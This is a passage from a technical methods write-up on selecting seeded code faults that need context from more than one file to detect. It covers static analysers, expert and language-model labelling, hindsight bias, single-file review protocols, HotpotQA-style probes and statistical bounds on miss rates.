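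The outcome in the last row of the table can be the most common. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) covers 15 Python vulnerabilities that developers introduced over several commits, or saved changes. Majumdar ran two analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on the code as it stood after each contributing commit, and again on the full codebase just before the fix. They caught 2 of the 15 in the first test and 4 in the second, and gave no relevant warning for the other 11 even with all the code present. The study splits the code by time rather than into pieces, and one person selected and labelled the cases, but it shows how little such a comparison may yield.

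One of the two early catches was also doubtful. The analyser flagged a password-like key written into the code, but the main vulnerability was that more than 200 entry points had no permission check. An experimenter who counted any warning in the right file as a detection would have credited the analyser with finding the missing checks from the warning about the key.

### Local cues that a slice does not reveal

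A slice that crosses a boundary shows that a value passes between pieces, but the value passes the same way in the clean twins. In the token example, the slices of both the faulty program and its clean twins run through `issue.py` and `verify.py`, so the slice alone cannot show that a reviewer needs both files to detect the fault.

Nor does the slice change in the leaky variant of `verify.py`, where the name `expires_at_ms` gives the fault away.

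Some code looks suspicious to reviewers regardless of what its callers do. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications, some already present and others seeded with an AI coding assistant. In one of these vulnerabilities, a function receives a piece of text called `label`, inserts it into a command and passes the command to the operating system's shell. Whether an attacker can control `label` depends on code outside the function, so the slice crosses the function's boundary. But a security reviewer would probably object to the function without seeing that code, because inserting unchecked text into a shell command is a well-known mistake.

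Evidence can also lie outside the slice. *DREA* (2026) describes a real vulnerability in a method called `publish`, which checks that a user has permission to publish but does not specify which draft the permission is for. The method looks safe by itself, but related methods such as `edit` and `delete_draft` pass the draft to their permission checks, and the default policy lets anyone publish.

The permission policy affects what `publish` does, so a complete slice would include it. The slice would leave out `edit` and `delete_draft`, which do not affect `publish`, even though comparing the methods makes the omission in `publish` stand out. A reviewer needs more than the function to notice the difference, but the whole file might be enough, because methods of the same class are usually in one file.

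Even if a slice stays inside one piece, that piece may not be enough to detect the fault, because the rule the code breaks may be written only in the project's README.

### Why silence proves little

An analyser can miss a bug that it is designed to find. In OpenSSL 1.0.1h, Pulse-X identified a latent crash in the function `chopup_args`, which `main` called under the conditions that cause the crash. Pulse-X could in principle have reported a manifest bug in `main`, but the call came after 20 conditional statements and two loops, and Pulse-X reached its limit on explored paths before it got to the call.

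Different analysers find different bugs. On the same version of OpenSSL, Meta's analyser Infer reported 39 bugs that developers later fixed, compared with Pulse-X's 19, and only 8 were on both lists. If an experimenter had taken the absence of a report from either tool as proof that the code had no bug, the result would often have depended on which tool they chose.

Infer found only one of the 33 real bugs that Guo and colleagues collected. Their tool, which uses a language model, found 29, and it still found 14 after they removed the step that retrieves context. Infer's failure to report a bug would therefore have been a poor guide to whether a language model could find it, even without the retrieved code.

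Some analysers also examine only one function at a time. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analysers and found that 191 track data flow and 60 examine control flow. Of those 60, 18 examine control flow only within individual procedures. Running such a tool on the whole program gives the same results as running it on each function separately.

Data flow that crosses files is no longer a serious obstacle for the better tools. Tal and colleagues tested Snyk Code, a commercial analyser made by their employer, on their 108 vulnerabilities. It found 40 of the 46 with data flow within one file and 49 of the 62 with data flow across files. Most of the difference came from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser. Without those cases, Snyk Code found about 85% of each group.

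Snyk Code failed at a different kind of boundary, missing all five cross-site scripting cases in which data passed from server code to a page in the browser. The token likewise leaves the program and comes back, so an analyser may fail to connect `issue.py` with `verify.py`.

Snyk Code also missed all three vulnerabilities that let users access or change data when they should not have been able to. Whether access is wrong depends on what the application's owners intended, which may not be written anywhere in the code. A language model run through Claude Code found two or three of the vulnerabilities, depending on the configuration, but three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate.

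The strongest of these configurations found 12 vulnerabilities that Snyk Code had missed, and in 5 of the 12 the data flow stayed inside one file. A static analyser can therefore miss a vulnerability even when all the relevant data flow is in one file. However, the model had access to the whole application, so this result doesn't show that it could have found any of the 5 from a single file.

Static analysis tools can also miss a vulnerability for simpler reasons. Four of the vulnerabilities in Majumdar's set performed dangerous operations through a project's own helper functions, one of which was called `exec_cmd()`. Semgrep and Bandit look for known function names, so they did not recognise `exec_cmd()`, but a human reader would guess from the name that it executes a command.

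### A custom rule for the token

In the token example, each file handles numbers, and comparing two numbers is legal. An ordinary analyser would therefore probably give no warning for either file, for the whole faulty program, or for the clean twins. This puts the example in the last row of the table, where the result is uninformative.

The experimenter can get a better test by writing a rule for this fault. The rule would specify that `time.time()` returns seconds, that multiplying by 1,000 converts them to milliseconds, and that comparing the two units is an error. It would also need to include the link between `sign` and `open_signed`. Writing such rules takes less work than it used to. *Antiproof* (2026), for instance, uses language models to write and refine code property graph queries for vulnerabilities that ordinary data-flow tools miss.

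With this rule, the analyser would give no warning for `issue.py` alone, because it contains no comparison, or for `verify.py` alone, because the unit of `expires_at` is unknown there. It would warn about the two files together but not about either clean twin. This is the most informative outcome in the table, and it shows that the analyser can recognise the fault when it has the necessary information.

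The rule would give the same results for the leaky variant, because it ignores variable names. If the experimenter added a rule that the suffix `_ms` means milliseconds, the analyser would find the fault from `verify.py` alone. A comment such as "expiry in ms" and a variable called `millis` would each need another rule. The analyser can rule out only the cues that the experimenter thought to describe, and a reviewer may notice others.

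## Labels given by experts and models

To catch cues that no rule covers, an experimenter can tell a person or a language model what the fault is, show them the piece that contains it, and ask whether a reviewer would need anything else to find it. Two studies examined much the same question for real vulnerabilities, and the answer was yes for every function in one study and for 72% of functions in the other.

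### Two researchers and 300 functions

Much of the research on machine learning for security assumes that a detector can tell whether a function is vulnerable from the function alone. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers and found that 88% defined the task this way. To test the assumption, they drew 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" at random from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul.

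Two security researchers on the team examined every function independently, which took more than 150 hours. They read the code change that had fixed the vulnerability and any public vulnerability report. In the first round, they had 15 minutes per function to decide whether it was the source of the vulnerability. The datasets label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but a fix often also changes functions that weren't the source, for example to pass along the size of a buffer. Only 151 of the 300 functions were actual sources.

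In the second round, the researchers judged whether a reader could accurately identify the vulnerability from the function alone. They concluded that this was impossible in all 151 cases and recorded what context was missing.

| What the verdict depended on | Functions | Share | Example of the missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| An external function | 73 | 48% | which values a helper function can return |
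| A function argument | 64 | 42% | whether any caller passes a null pointer |
| A global variable or macro | 9 | 6% | whether a build setting gives a buffer a fixed size |
| A type declaration | 3 | 2% | how much memory one menu item takes up |
| The execution environment | 2 | 1% | whether a certain file exists on the user's machine |

The split between the first two rows depends partly on a convention. Developers could have fixed some of the vulnerabilities in either a function or its caller, and in those cases the researchers blamed only the called function. If they had blamed the caller, some of the "argument" cases would have become "external function" cases.

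Risse and colleagues also took 30 functions labelled secure from each dataset and, for each function, tried to invent a reasonable program in which it would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82 of the 90.

These results cast doubt on benchmarks that score detectors on isolated functions. Risse and colleagues also found that a classifier that saw only word counts came close to the best published scores on two of the datasets. The results are less useful for choosing seeded faults. If every vulnerable function needs context, and nine in ten secure functions would be vulnerable in some other context, then "context-dependent" describes almost any function. The unguarded division by `num_splits` gets the same label as a function with no visible weakness, although only the second would suit an experiment on splitting.

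### What agreement between judges shows

The two researchers agreed on 82% of functions in the first round and 98% in the second, and settled the rest by discussion. For the second round, Risse and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.96. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each handed out the same labels at random:

```text
kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
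```

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.96 sounds like strong evidence that the researchers could tell context-dependent vulnerabilities from self-contained ones, but it cannot describe the 151 functions alone. Suppose one researcher at first called a share a of them self-contained, and the other a share b. These two groups can't overlap, because a function that both researchers called self-contained would have kept that label, and none did. So:

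```text
observed = 1 − a − b
chance   = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab = 1 − a − b + 2ab
```

The observed agreement is never higher than the chance agreement, so kappa would be zero or negative. The reported value does fit a calculation over all 300 functions, about half of which had already dropped out in the first round. Chance agreement would then be about 50%, giving a kappa of (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96. Much of that kappa would come from functions that nobody needed to label for context.

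The 98% agreement still suggests that both researchers applied the same rule. But two judges who always answer "needs context" will agree perfectly, even if they are wrong. No function ended up with the other label, so the study can't show that these judges would have recognised a self-contained fault. An experimenter can check this by slipping in a few, such as a write past the end of an array that the function has just declared.

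Judges can also agree because they share a source of error. Both researchers read the same fixes and vulnerability reports, so a misleading report could have misled both. There may also be no single right answer. Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues (2025) labelled the context behind thousands of vulnerabilities in *SecVulEval* and concluded that "relevant context" is not an objective quantity.

### Why a model's count was lower

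Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, trained a model called VulAgentRL to look up code outside a function before deciding whether the function is vulnerable. To find out how often this would be necessary, they gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the bodies of 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of the confirmed defect, and had it judge whether the body alone was enough for a correct verdict. It classified 99 (71.7%) as requiring outside evidence. That evidence was most often in a function that the vulnerable one called (60%), and otherwise in checks made by the caller (19%), external types and constants (13%), or earlier steps of the data flow (8%).

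Chance can't explain the difference from 151 out of 151. If 28% of vulnerable functions were self-contained in both populations, a random sample of 151 would almost certainly include some. The two samples came from different collections of vulnerabilities, and Li, Zhang and colleagues don't describe a manual check like the one that removed half of the functions in the earlier study.

The judges probably also used different standards. The table below shows each location as a share of all vulnerable functions, including those the judge called self-contained.

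| Where the missing information was | Risse and colleagues | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A called function | 48% | 43% |
| The caller, arguments or earlier data flow | 42% | 19% |
| Types, global variables and constants | 8% | 9% |
| The execution environment | 1% | not a category |
| Nowhere, because the function was enough | 0% | 28% |

The categories don't match exactly, but most of the difference is in the second row, probably because the model often considered a function faulty if it failed to check its own arguments, while the human researchers left the question open until they knew what the callers did. For example, the division by `num_splits` needs context under the researchers' standard, but under the model's looser standard the missing check is enough to count as a bug.

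The standard also depends on what a judge expects a reader to know. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a vulnerability in which the function `npcm8xx_gpio_fw` uses the result of `devm_kasprintf` without checking for null. They say that nobody can observe the vulnerability from the first function alone, because it depends on whether the second can return null. Qwen3-4B, a small model, consistently judged such code safe until they also supplied the code of the called functions. But they call `devm_kasprintf` a well-established helper in the Linux kernel, and an experienced kernel developer would probably know that it returns null when memory runs out. Judges with different readers in mind could therefore reasonably disagree about whether this fault is context-dependent or self-contained.

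The summary of the defect can also give the judge information that would otherwise have to come from the caller's code. For example, `pj_scan_get_char`, which is one of the 138 functions or a close relative, reads the next character of a message without checking that it is still inside the buffer. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the program defines the end of the buffer and on whether a caller can move the reading position past it. If the judge learns from the summary that a malformed message does move it past the end, the judge may decide that the unchecked read was enough to reveal the fault.

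The human researchers knew the answer too, so this knowledge alone doesn't explain the gap. But they could look up the callers in the project, while the model worked from a function body and a summary, so its statements about where the evidence lay are partly guesses about code it had not seen. Li, Zhang and colleagues report no human check of these labels. In the same paper, they decline to use a language model as a judge during training because such judges often fail to tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

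### Judging with the answer in hand

People who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) is a classic paper on it.

Radiologists have measured a similar effect. When a woman develops breast cancer between two screenings, they re-examine her earlier mammogram, which colleagues had read as normal, to see whether the cancer was already visible. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which radiologists who knew they were reviewing such mammograms classified some of them as positive more often than radiologists who came across them unannounced in their routine work.

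If judges of code behave similarly, they will overrate the clues inside a piece and call too many faults self-contained. But knowing the answer could also make them underrate those clues. A judge who has followed a fault from the caller to the crash may think that a reviewer needs every step, when the reviewer would have objected to a missing check immediately. An experimenter therefore can't assume that informed labels err only toward calling faults self-contained, which is the safer error.

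Naming the missing context is also much easier after learning what the fault is. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a vulnerable function, its fix and the public description of the vulnerability, and asked which outside variables, functions and types a reader would need. They checked 100 of its answers by hand and accepted 83% of those they could score. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 had to request the context it needed without seeing the answer. It identified 28% of the external functions on the earlier lists, 20% of the type definitions, 19% of the global variables and 4% of the function arguments. The two tests used different scoring, and newer models might do better, but the fact that a judge who knows the fault can name the right file is poor evidence that a reviewer would think to ask for it.

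Li, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this problem in another part of their work. When they used a model to produce example investigations for training VulAgentRL, they told it only the general category of each weakness. They expected that, with the full description, it would merely justify a conclusion it had already been given. They did not limit the information given to the judge of the 138 functions in this way.

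Telling an informed judge to ignore the answer is unlikely to be enough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested a comparable instruction on nine language models with questions about world events. The models' training data could have included the outcomes of some events but not others, and the models did much better on the first group. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of this gap. When the models also wrote out their reasoning, about 98% of it contained no reference to later events, yet their forecasts still benefited from what they knew. So even if a judge's explanation shows no sign of the answer, an experimenter can't conclude that the answer had no influence.

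Those models had learned the outcomes in training, so no prompt could remove them. A description of a seeded fault is easier to withhold. Radiologists do this by reading the images twice. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first read 110 earlier examinations without knowing which women had later developed cancer. The 53 examinations in which all five found nothing stayed classified as negative. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 with access to the later images and diagnoses. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* also included 90 normal mammograms so that readers would not assume there was always something to find.

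A judge of seeded faults can first write down anything suspicious in each piece, without knowing what the fault is. Some of the pieces come from clean twins, which are the same except that they lack the fault. Only then does the judge learn what the fault is and label it. If the judge later calls a cue obvious, the experimenter can check whether they wrote it down before learning about the fault.

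### Unprovable but still suspicious

A judge without hindsight could still give a misleading label. Risse and colleagues asked, in effect, whether anyone could prove the fault from the piece alone, but an experiment on splitting also needs pieces that would not lead anyone to suspect a fault.

A later study, which shares an author with theirs, got a very different answer. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, collected 50 recent vulnerabilities and showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the function responsible for each. Their prompt asked the model to work out what the developer had assumed and when those assumptions would fail. The model named the known root cause for 39 of the 50. For 33 of those, it did not report the same cause in the repaired function, so it was not just flagging any similar code.

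The test favored the model in some ways. Liu and Böhme kept only functions that contained the root cause, and the model produced about six findings per function. It listed the known cause first for 23 of the 50. Most of the flaws were also logic errors, such as missing permission checks, while the earlier study dealt largely with memory errors in C. Still, the result shows that a single function can contain strong evidence of a fault without proving it.

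Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function and judged 13 of the 50 to be false alarms. In 10 of these, the model had correctly identified what would cause a failure, but a caller or a called function prevented it. A reviewer would have needed to see that other code to know that the finding was wrong.

One of the real vulnerabilities was in a function that cancels a payment. The function checks that the payment belongs to the right website but not that it belongs to the user who asked for the cancellation. Liu and Böhme call flaws of this type context-independent, because any code that relies on an unchecked assumption of this kind is vulnerable. Under the completion test, however, the function is locally innocent, because a caller could check the user first. A seeded fault like this would pass strict labelling but would not work as a test of splitting, because many reviewers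 would object to the function on its own.

Another vulnerability comes closer to needing cross-boundary context. A file-sharing function, `withPermShare`, checked that a user had permission to share a file but did not enforce the application's rule that users who may not download a file may not share it. The model missed the vulnerability. Sharing and downloading could reasonably be separate permissions, so someone reading only the function has little reason to expect the rule.

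The judge's answer therefore depends on how the question is worded. In the token example, neither version of `verify.py` proves that the program is faulty, but a judge asked whether the file looks suspicious will probably object to the leaky variant and accept the original.

### Using labels to choose faults

The human labelling took about half an hour per function, and a model can do it much faster. Either takes little effort compared with an experiment on reviewers, so it makes sense to sort candidate faults by label before running one.

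Labels from experts and models are more useful if the judge supplies evidence that the experimenter can check. A judge who says that one piece does not prove the fault should write a correct program that runs the piece unchanged. For `verify.py`, this is the twin that uses seconds throughout. Once that program exists, it no longer matters how much the judge knew or whether a second judge agrees. A judge who says that the piece reveals the fault should quote the part that reveals it. In the leaky variant, this is the suffix `_ms`, which the experimenter can remove before showing the file to anyone else.

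The judge should also state the missing information as a specific fact, such as "`issue.py` stores the expiry in milliseconds". The experimenter can then search for that fact in the summaries, documentation and tests that reviewers of `verify.py` will receive.

If a judge wrongly calls a fault self-contained, the experimenter loses one candidate and can seed another. Wrongly saying that nobody would suspect the fault lets an unsuitable one into the experiment, and only reviewers who don't know the answer can reveal that mistake.

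## Showing reviewers one piece at a time

The most direct way to test whether reviewers can detect a fault from one piece is to show only that piece to reviewers who don't know about the fault and read what they report. In the token example, some reviewers see only `issue.py` and others see only `verify.py`. If any of them can reliably identify the clash between seconds and milliseconds, the fault is unsuitable for an experiment on splitting, regardless of the results from the slices and labels.

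### How to run the review

1. Collect every version of each piece the fault involves, from the faulty program and from its clean twins. For the token this gives four files, since `issue.py` and `verify.py` can each use seconds or milliseconds.
2. Attach whatever summaries, signatures and documentation the reviewers in the real experiment will receive with that piece.
3. Shuffle the pieces and give each one to a reviewer with the same instructions and no hint that it contains a fault.
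4. Ask for every problem the reviewer can find, and for what would go wrong in each case.
5. Repeat this several times for each piece, using the strongest reviewers available.
6. Have someone who doesn't know which program a piece came from compare the reports with a description of the seeded fault, and credit only the reports that name it.

A person should see only one version of each file, because a second version would show them what had changed. A model can review all the versions if each review starts in a new session.

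The fourth step matters because a reviewer may notice a fault and leave it out of the report. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) had language models review 1,438 code changes, and counted a success when a comment led to the same correction the developers had made. When the models saw only the changed lines and were asked for the single most important issue, the success rate was 17.15%. Asking for all issues raised it to 21.83%, with about three comments per change instead of one. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts, but the experimenter wants to know whether a reviewer can see the fault at all, so a fault the reviewer ranks third still counts as seen.

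One of their examples behaves as a context-dependent fault should. In it, a new function calls `EventsV1alpha1()`, an outdated version of an interface. Given only the changed lines, the model suggested checking that a build exists before deleting it, and it missed the outdated call even when it could list every problem it found. It caught the call once the researchers added a related file that used `EventsV1beta1()`. A reviewer who already knew about the newer version could have caught it from the name.

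The instructions can also make reviewers look weaker than they are. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) describes a test of six language models on pairs of code snippets, one with a bug and one without. A model scored on a pair only if it judged both snippets correctly. A reviewer who flags a fixed share q of all code, buggy or not, gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%. With a basic prompt, most of the models scored 25% or less. When the prompt included a fix for a similar bug, their accuracy rose to a moderate level, although the smaller models still struggled. An experimenter who tried only the basic prompt would have concluded that the bugs were undetectable from the snippets.

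It is therefore worth running a second round in which the reviewers know what type of fault to look for, such as mismatched units of time. This will produce more hits but also more false alarms, so the clean twins become more important. They matter even with a neutral prompt, because language models tend to reject correct code, which *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls overcorrection. The same paper warns that small changes in wording can shift a model's verdicts, and suggests several paraphrases of each prompt.

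One run per piece is too few. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, by a system built on a language model. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 problems, and together they reported 243 different ones. Of these, 56 appeared in every scan and 55 appeared in only one. On average, three scans found about three quarters of the 243.

Findings that match a known vulnerability seem to recur more consistently across runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 134 of the 158 findings that matched one of Snyk's reference vulnerabilities appeared in all five runs, compared with 22 of the 161 other findings. The reference list came from Snyk's own static analyser, so it probably favours vulnerabilities with a recognisable pattern. Findings based on a faint cue in a seeded piece may be more like the other findings, half of which appeared in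 only one of the five runs.

Misses also mean little if the reviewers would have missed any fault in that format. The experimenter can check this by mixing in some self-contained faults, preferably in the same place as the seeded ones. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), a study of how language models adapt code to a new project, made a similar comparison by having a model insert isolated bugs where the context-dependent ones had been. Two people checked that each bug was in the right place and visible without context. In `issue.py`, the experimenter could subtract the hour instead of adding it, so that every token expires before the user receives it. If reviewers catch that fault but still miss the mismatched units, the format did not cause the miss.

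The last step needs a rule for remarks that don't claim anything is wrong. Someone who reads the original `verify.py` may write "make sure `expires_at` is in seconds", which is good advice for the clean program too. But in a real split review, this remark might prompt whoever combines the findings to open `issue.py`. The experimenter should count such remarks separately from reports that assert the fault, and define both categories before reading any reviews.

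### Issues that supposedly needed the repository

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, shows why labels cannot replace this kind of review. It contains 1,505 review comments on 200 proposed code changes from 50 popular repositories in ten programming languages. Of these comments, 391 came from the original human reviews and 1,114 from six language models, and the researchers kept only comments that human annotators had confirmed. The annotators, 80 senior software engineers, also recorded how much context a reviewer would need to write each comment. Two engineers labelled each comment independently, and a team of six settled disagreements.

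| Label | What a reviewer would need | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | the block of changed lines | 754 |
| File | the whole file around that block | 518 |
| Repository | other files, or information about the change such as its description | 233 |

Zhang and colleagues then tested five of the six models. In the condition without retrieved code, each model received one block of changed lines at a time, with the title and description of the whole change. The table shows the percentage of issues each model reported.

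| Model, no retrieved code | Diff | File | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.66 | 43.82 | 42.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.76 | 40.54 | 38.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.26 | 32.43 | 36.91 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.43 | 24.90 | 21.03 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 33.82 | 22.59 | 17.60 |

GPT-5.2 reported 100 of the 233 issues that the engineers said nobody could raise without the repository. GPT-5.2 and Claude reported repository-level issues at rates only 7 or 8 points lower than diff-level issues, a difference of about twice its standard error if we treat the comments as independent. But Qwen3-Coder's rate fell by almost half. An experimenter who chose seeded faults by such labels and then tested a strong model could end up with many faults that the model can find from one piece.

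The figures overstate the problem, though, because the repository label covers issues that depend on the title and description, and every model received both. In one example, a change stopped a program from sending certain `id` fields to an outside service, but missed one. Claude pointed out the omission and cited the purpose of the change. Some reviewers who know the purpose may not need the other files.

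The models also wrote many comments, of which about 7% of GPT-5.2's and 9% of Claude's matched a listed issue. Some of the others may have been correct, since no list of issues in real code is complete. But the benchmark has no clean twins, so nobody can tell how often a model would have written the same comment about code without the issue.

The models also had an advantage because all five had helped to write the list. It could include only issues from the models' output or the original reviews, so it leans towards the kinds of issue these models tend to generate.

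Retrieving more code barely changed the results. When Zhang and colleagues added the three most similar excerpts from the repository, GPT-5.2's rate on repository-level issues went from 42.92% to 40.34% with one search method and 41.63% with another. Claude's stayed at 38.63% with the first and rose to 40.77% with the second. Perhaps the searches rarely found the relevant code, or perhaps the models didn't need it for the issues they could report. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which is one reason to also run a full-context control.

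In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 commented on the right lines for 73.89% of all the issues but described the right problem for only 47.11%, so crediting any comment in the right place would have inflated its hit rate by more than half. Of the 1,145 listed issues that at least one of the six models raised, 1,027 were raised by only one. Repeated reviews by the same model also differ, and *SWR-Bench* (2025) showed that combining them finds more true defects. When reviewers see only one piece, a miss by several different reviewers is therefore stronger evidence that the fault needs cross-boundary context than a miss by one strong reviewer.

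### A precedent in question answering

Question-answering researchers met the same difficulty several years earlier. HotpotQA contains about 113,000 questions, each intended to require facts from two paragraphs. In the version most relevant here, a model receives those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. By 2020, models were scoring well, but their scores alone did not establish that they had learned to combine facts.

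In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) checked whether models had to connect facts from different paragraphs to answer multi-hop questions. One of their examples asks which country became independent when the Cold War began. One paragraph says the Cold War started in 1947, and another says India became independent that year. But only one paragraph mentions any country becoming independent, so a model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War began. They called this disconnected reasoning, or DiRe.

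Trivedi and colleagues' probe removes supporting facts. For a question that rests on facts A and B, the model answers once without A and once without B, and the probe keeps the answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is right, the model didn't need both facts at once. For a question with n facts, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide them into two groups, and the question counts as answerable by disconnected reasoning if any division yields the right answer. To avoid crediting the probe with questions that the model normally gets wrong, they took the lower of the probe score and the model's ordinary score on each question.

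XLNet, then a recent large language model, scored 71.9 out of 100 on HotpotQA, measured by how well the words of its answers matched the correct ones. Only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts. A much simpler, older model earned about as many points that way, so most of XLNet's advantage came from better shortcuts. To check the probe, Trivedi and colleagues built a model that could read only one paragraph at a time. It scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, as it should, because it cannot combine facts from different paragraphs.

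A single-piece reviewer gets only one file, while a model under the probe gets every paragraph except the missing facts. Experimenters can copy the probe by giving reviewers the whole program without `issue.py`, and then the whole program without `verify.py`. If reviewers still find the token fault, there must be evidence of it elsewhere, such as a README rule about time units. The probe can therefore uncover a second minimal sufficient set that the experimenter overlooked.

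Trivedi and colleagues also changed the dataset to reward shortcuts less. They made three versions of each question, one with both supporting facts and two with one of them removed. They also dropped an irrelevant paragraph from the complete version so that its length would not give it away. A model had to say which versions contained enough information, and it got no credit for its answer if it was wrong about any of them. A trained XLNet could score 59.8 through disconnected reasoning on the original questions, but only 40.7 on the new dataset. The two incomplete versions serve much the same purpose as clean twins, since a model that gives the same response with and without the crucial information gets no credit.

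A year later, some of the same researchers tried to build the dependence in from the start. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) chained simple questions together so that the answer to one was part of the next. They then hid that answer and discarded the chain if a model could still solve the second question. A model limited to one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on the new questions. Without the filter it would have scored 59.2, so chaining the questions did little by itself. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 on a stricter version that paired each question with one that lacked a necessary fact. Similarly, a seeded fault designed to span two files still has to be tested on reviewers who see only one of them.

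Other researchers tried to train models not to rely on disconnected reasoning, with mixed success. Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, reduced the score BERT could reach through disconnected reasoning from 47.5 to 45.5 for answering the question and from 64.1 to 54.6 for picking out the supporting sentences. The same method changed XLNet's scores by about one point or less on both tasks. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) used the probe to show that a new model relied on shortcuts less than an earlier one.

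*FactCG* (2025) also applied this idea to fact checking. It took claims that needed at least two sentences of a document for support, and removed a sentence from every set of sentences that would have been enough to support them. AlignScore, an earlier fact checker, stopped accepting only 18% of the claims it had correctly accepted with the full document. The best of the new models by this measure stopped accepting 54%, but still accepted nearly half without the necessary evidence.

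Newer language models can also supply the missing link from memory. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning, describes models that connect the first and last items in a chain directly because they have seen the two together before. In one study, performance fell by nearly a factor of three without such shortcuts. Relying on memory may count as cheating in tests with other purposes, but not in single-piece review, because a reviewer who remembers the unit of the public `exp` field has found the fault from one file.

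### What 60 misses can establish

Suppose 60 reviewers see only `verify.py` and none names the fault. Their true hit rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 60 misses would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The experimenter can therefore say with 95% confidence that the hit rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives approximately the same upper bound.

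This applies to similar reviewers with similar instructions, assuming their reviews are independent. It does not limit what a better reviewer could do, since the total variation distance may still be large.

A rate of 5% sounds negligible, but a split review gives every piece to someone. If a fault touches five pieces and each reviewer has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of them does is:

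```text
1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%
```

This again assumes independence. If the reviewers tend to succeed on the same occasions, the chance is lower, but at least 5%. If they never succeed on the same occasion, it is 25%. With twenty independent pieces, it would be 64%.

The experimenter can get a much tighter limit from the same reviews by treating each set of five as one trial. If 60 complete sets produce no hit, the chance that a set finds the fault is below about 5%, by the same calculation as before. The 22.6% figure assumes that all five rates are at their upper limits at once, which would make 300 misses in a row extremely unlikely. To use this method, the experimenter needs to record the results of complete sets as well as hits per file.

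How the 60 reviews are divided among faults also matters. Sixty reviews of one fault don't show whether other faults leak. Reviewing six faults ten times each gives the same total, but a fault that leaks will probably leak in many of its ten reviews. If each fault is found either every time or never, the repetitions add nothing, and six faults without a hit leave an upper limit of 39% on the share of faults that leak. For code benchmarks, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) likewise recommends two or three runs per problem as a pilot, spending the rest of the budget on more problems, and calculating intervals from whole problems, never from pooled runs. One of its methods, resampling the problems, doesn't work if every result is a miss, because the interval then has zero width.

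When some reviewers name the fault, their hit rate can be compared with the rate for the clean twin. If 6 of 60 reviewers name the fault in the faulty version and 5 of 60 name it in the twin, the gap is under 2 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +12 points. Sixty reviews of each version can rule out a large leak but will often miss a leak of 10 points.

### Keeping the faults that reviewers missed

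Discarding the faults that someone found in the review improves the set, but reviewers could have found some of the remaining faults and happened to miss them. Suppose an experimenter starts with 100 candidates and keeps every fault that no reviewer finds. Of these candidates, 50 are impossible to find from one piece, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each of the other 50.

| Reviews per fault (invented example) | Faults kept | Share of those that leak | Hit rate in new reviews |
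|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 41% | 12% |
| 3 | 67 | 26% | 8% |
| 10 | 51 | 3% | 1% |

The hit rate for the kept faults during screening is zero in every row because the experimenter discarded any fault that was detected. The zero follows from this selection rule, so it is not a finding. The meaningful figure is in the last column, and obtaining it requires new reviews.

Rankings of language models have the same weakness in reverse, since the top model has usually been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The error in the leader's score averaged 2.38 percentage points, and their statistical correction reduced it to 0.73. For faults, the simplest remedy is to select on one set of results and measure on another, as they did to measure the error.

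New reviews by the same model reduce the effect of chance but don't reveal the model's blind spots. A model that never comments on units of time will pass the leaky `verify.py` however many times it reviews it, although a different model might object to `expires_at_ms` at once. It would also be circular to test the screening model later on the faults it helped to choose. Those faults were included because it missed them in single pieces, so it would look worse at split review than it is, and worse than a rival that had no part in the screening.

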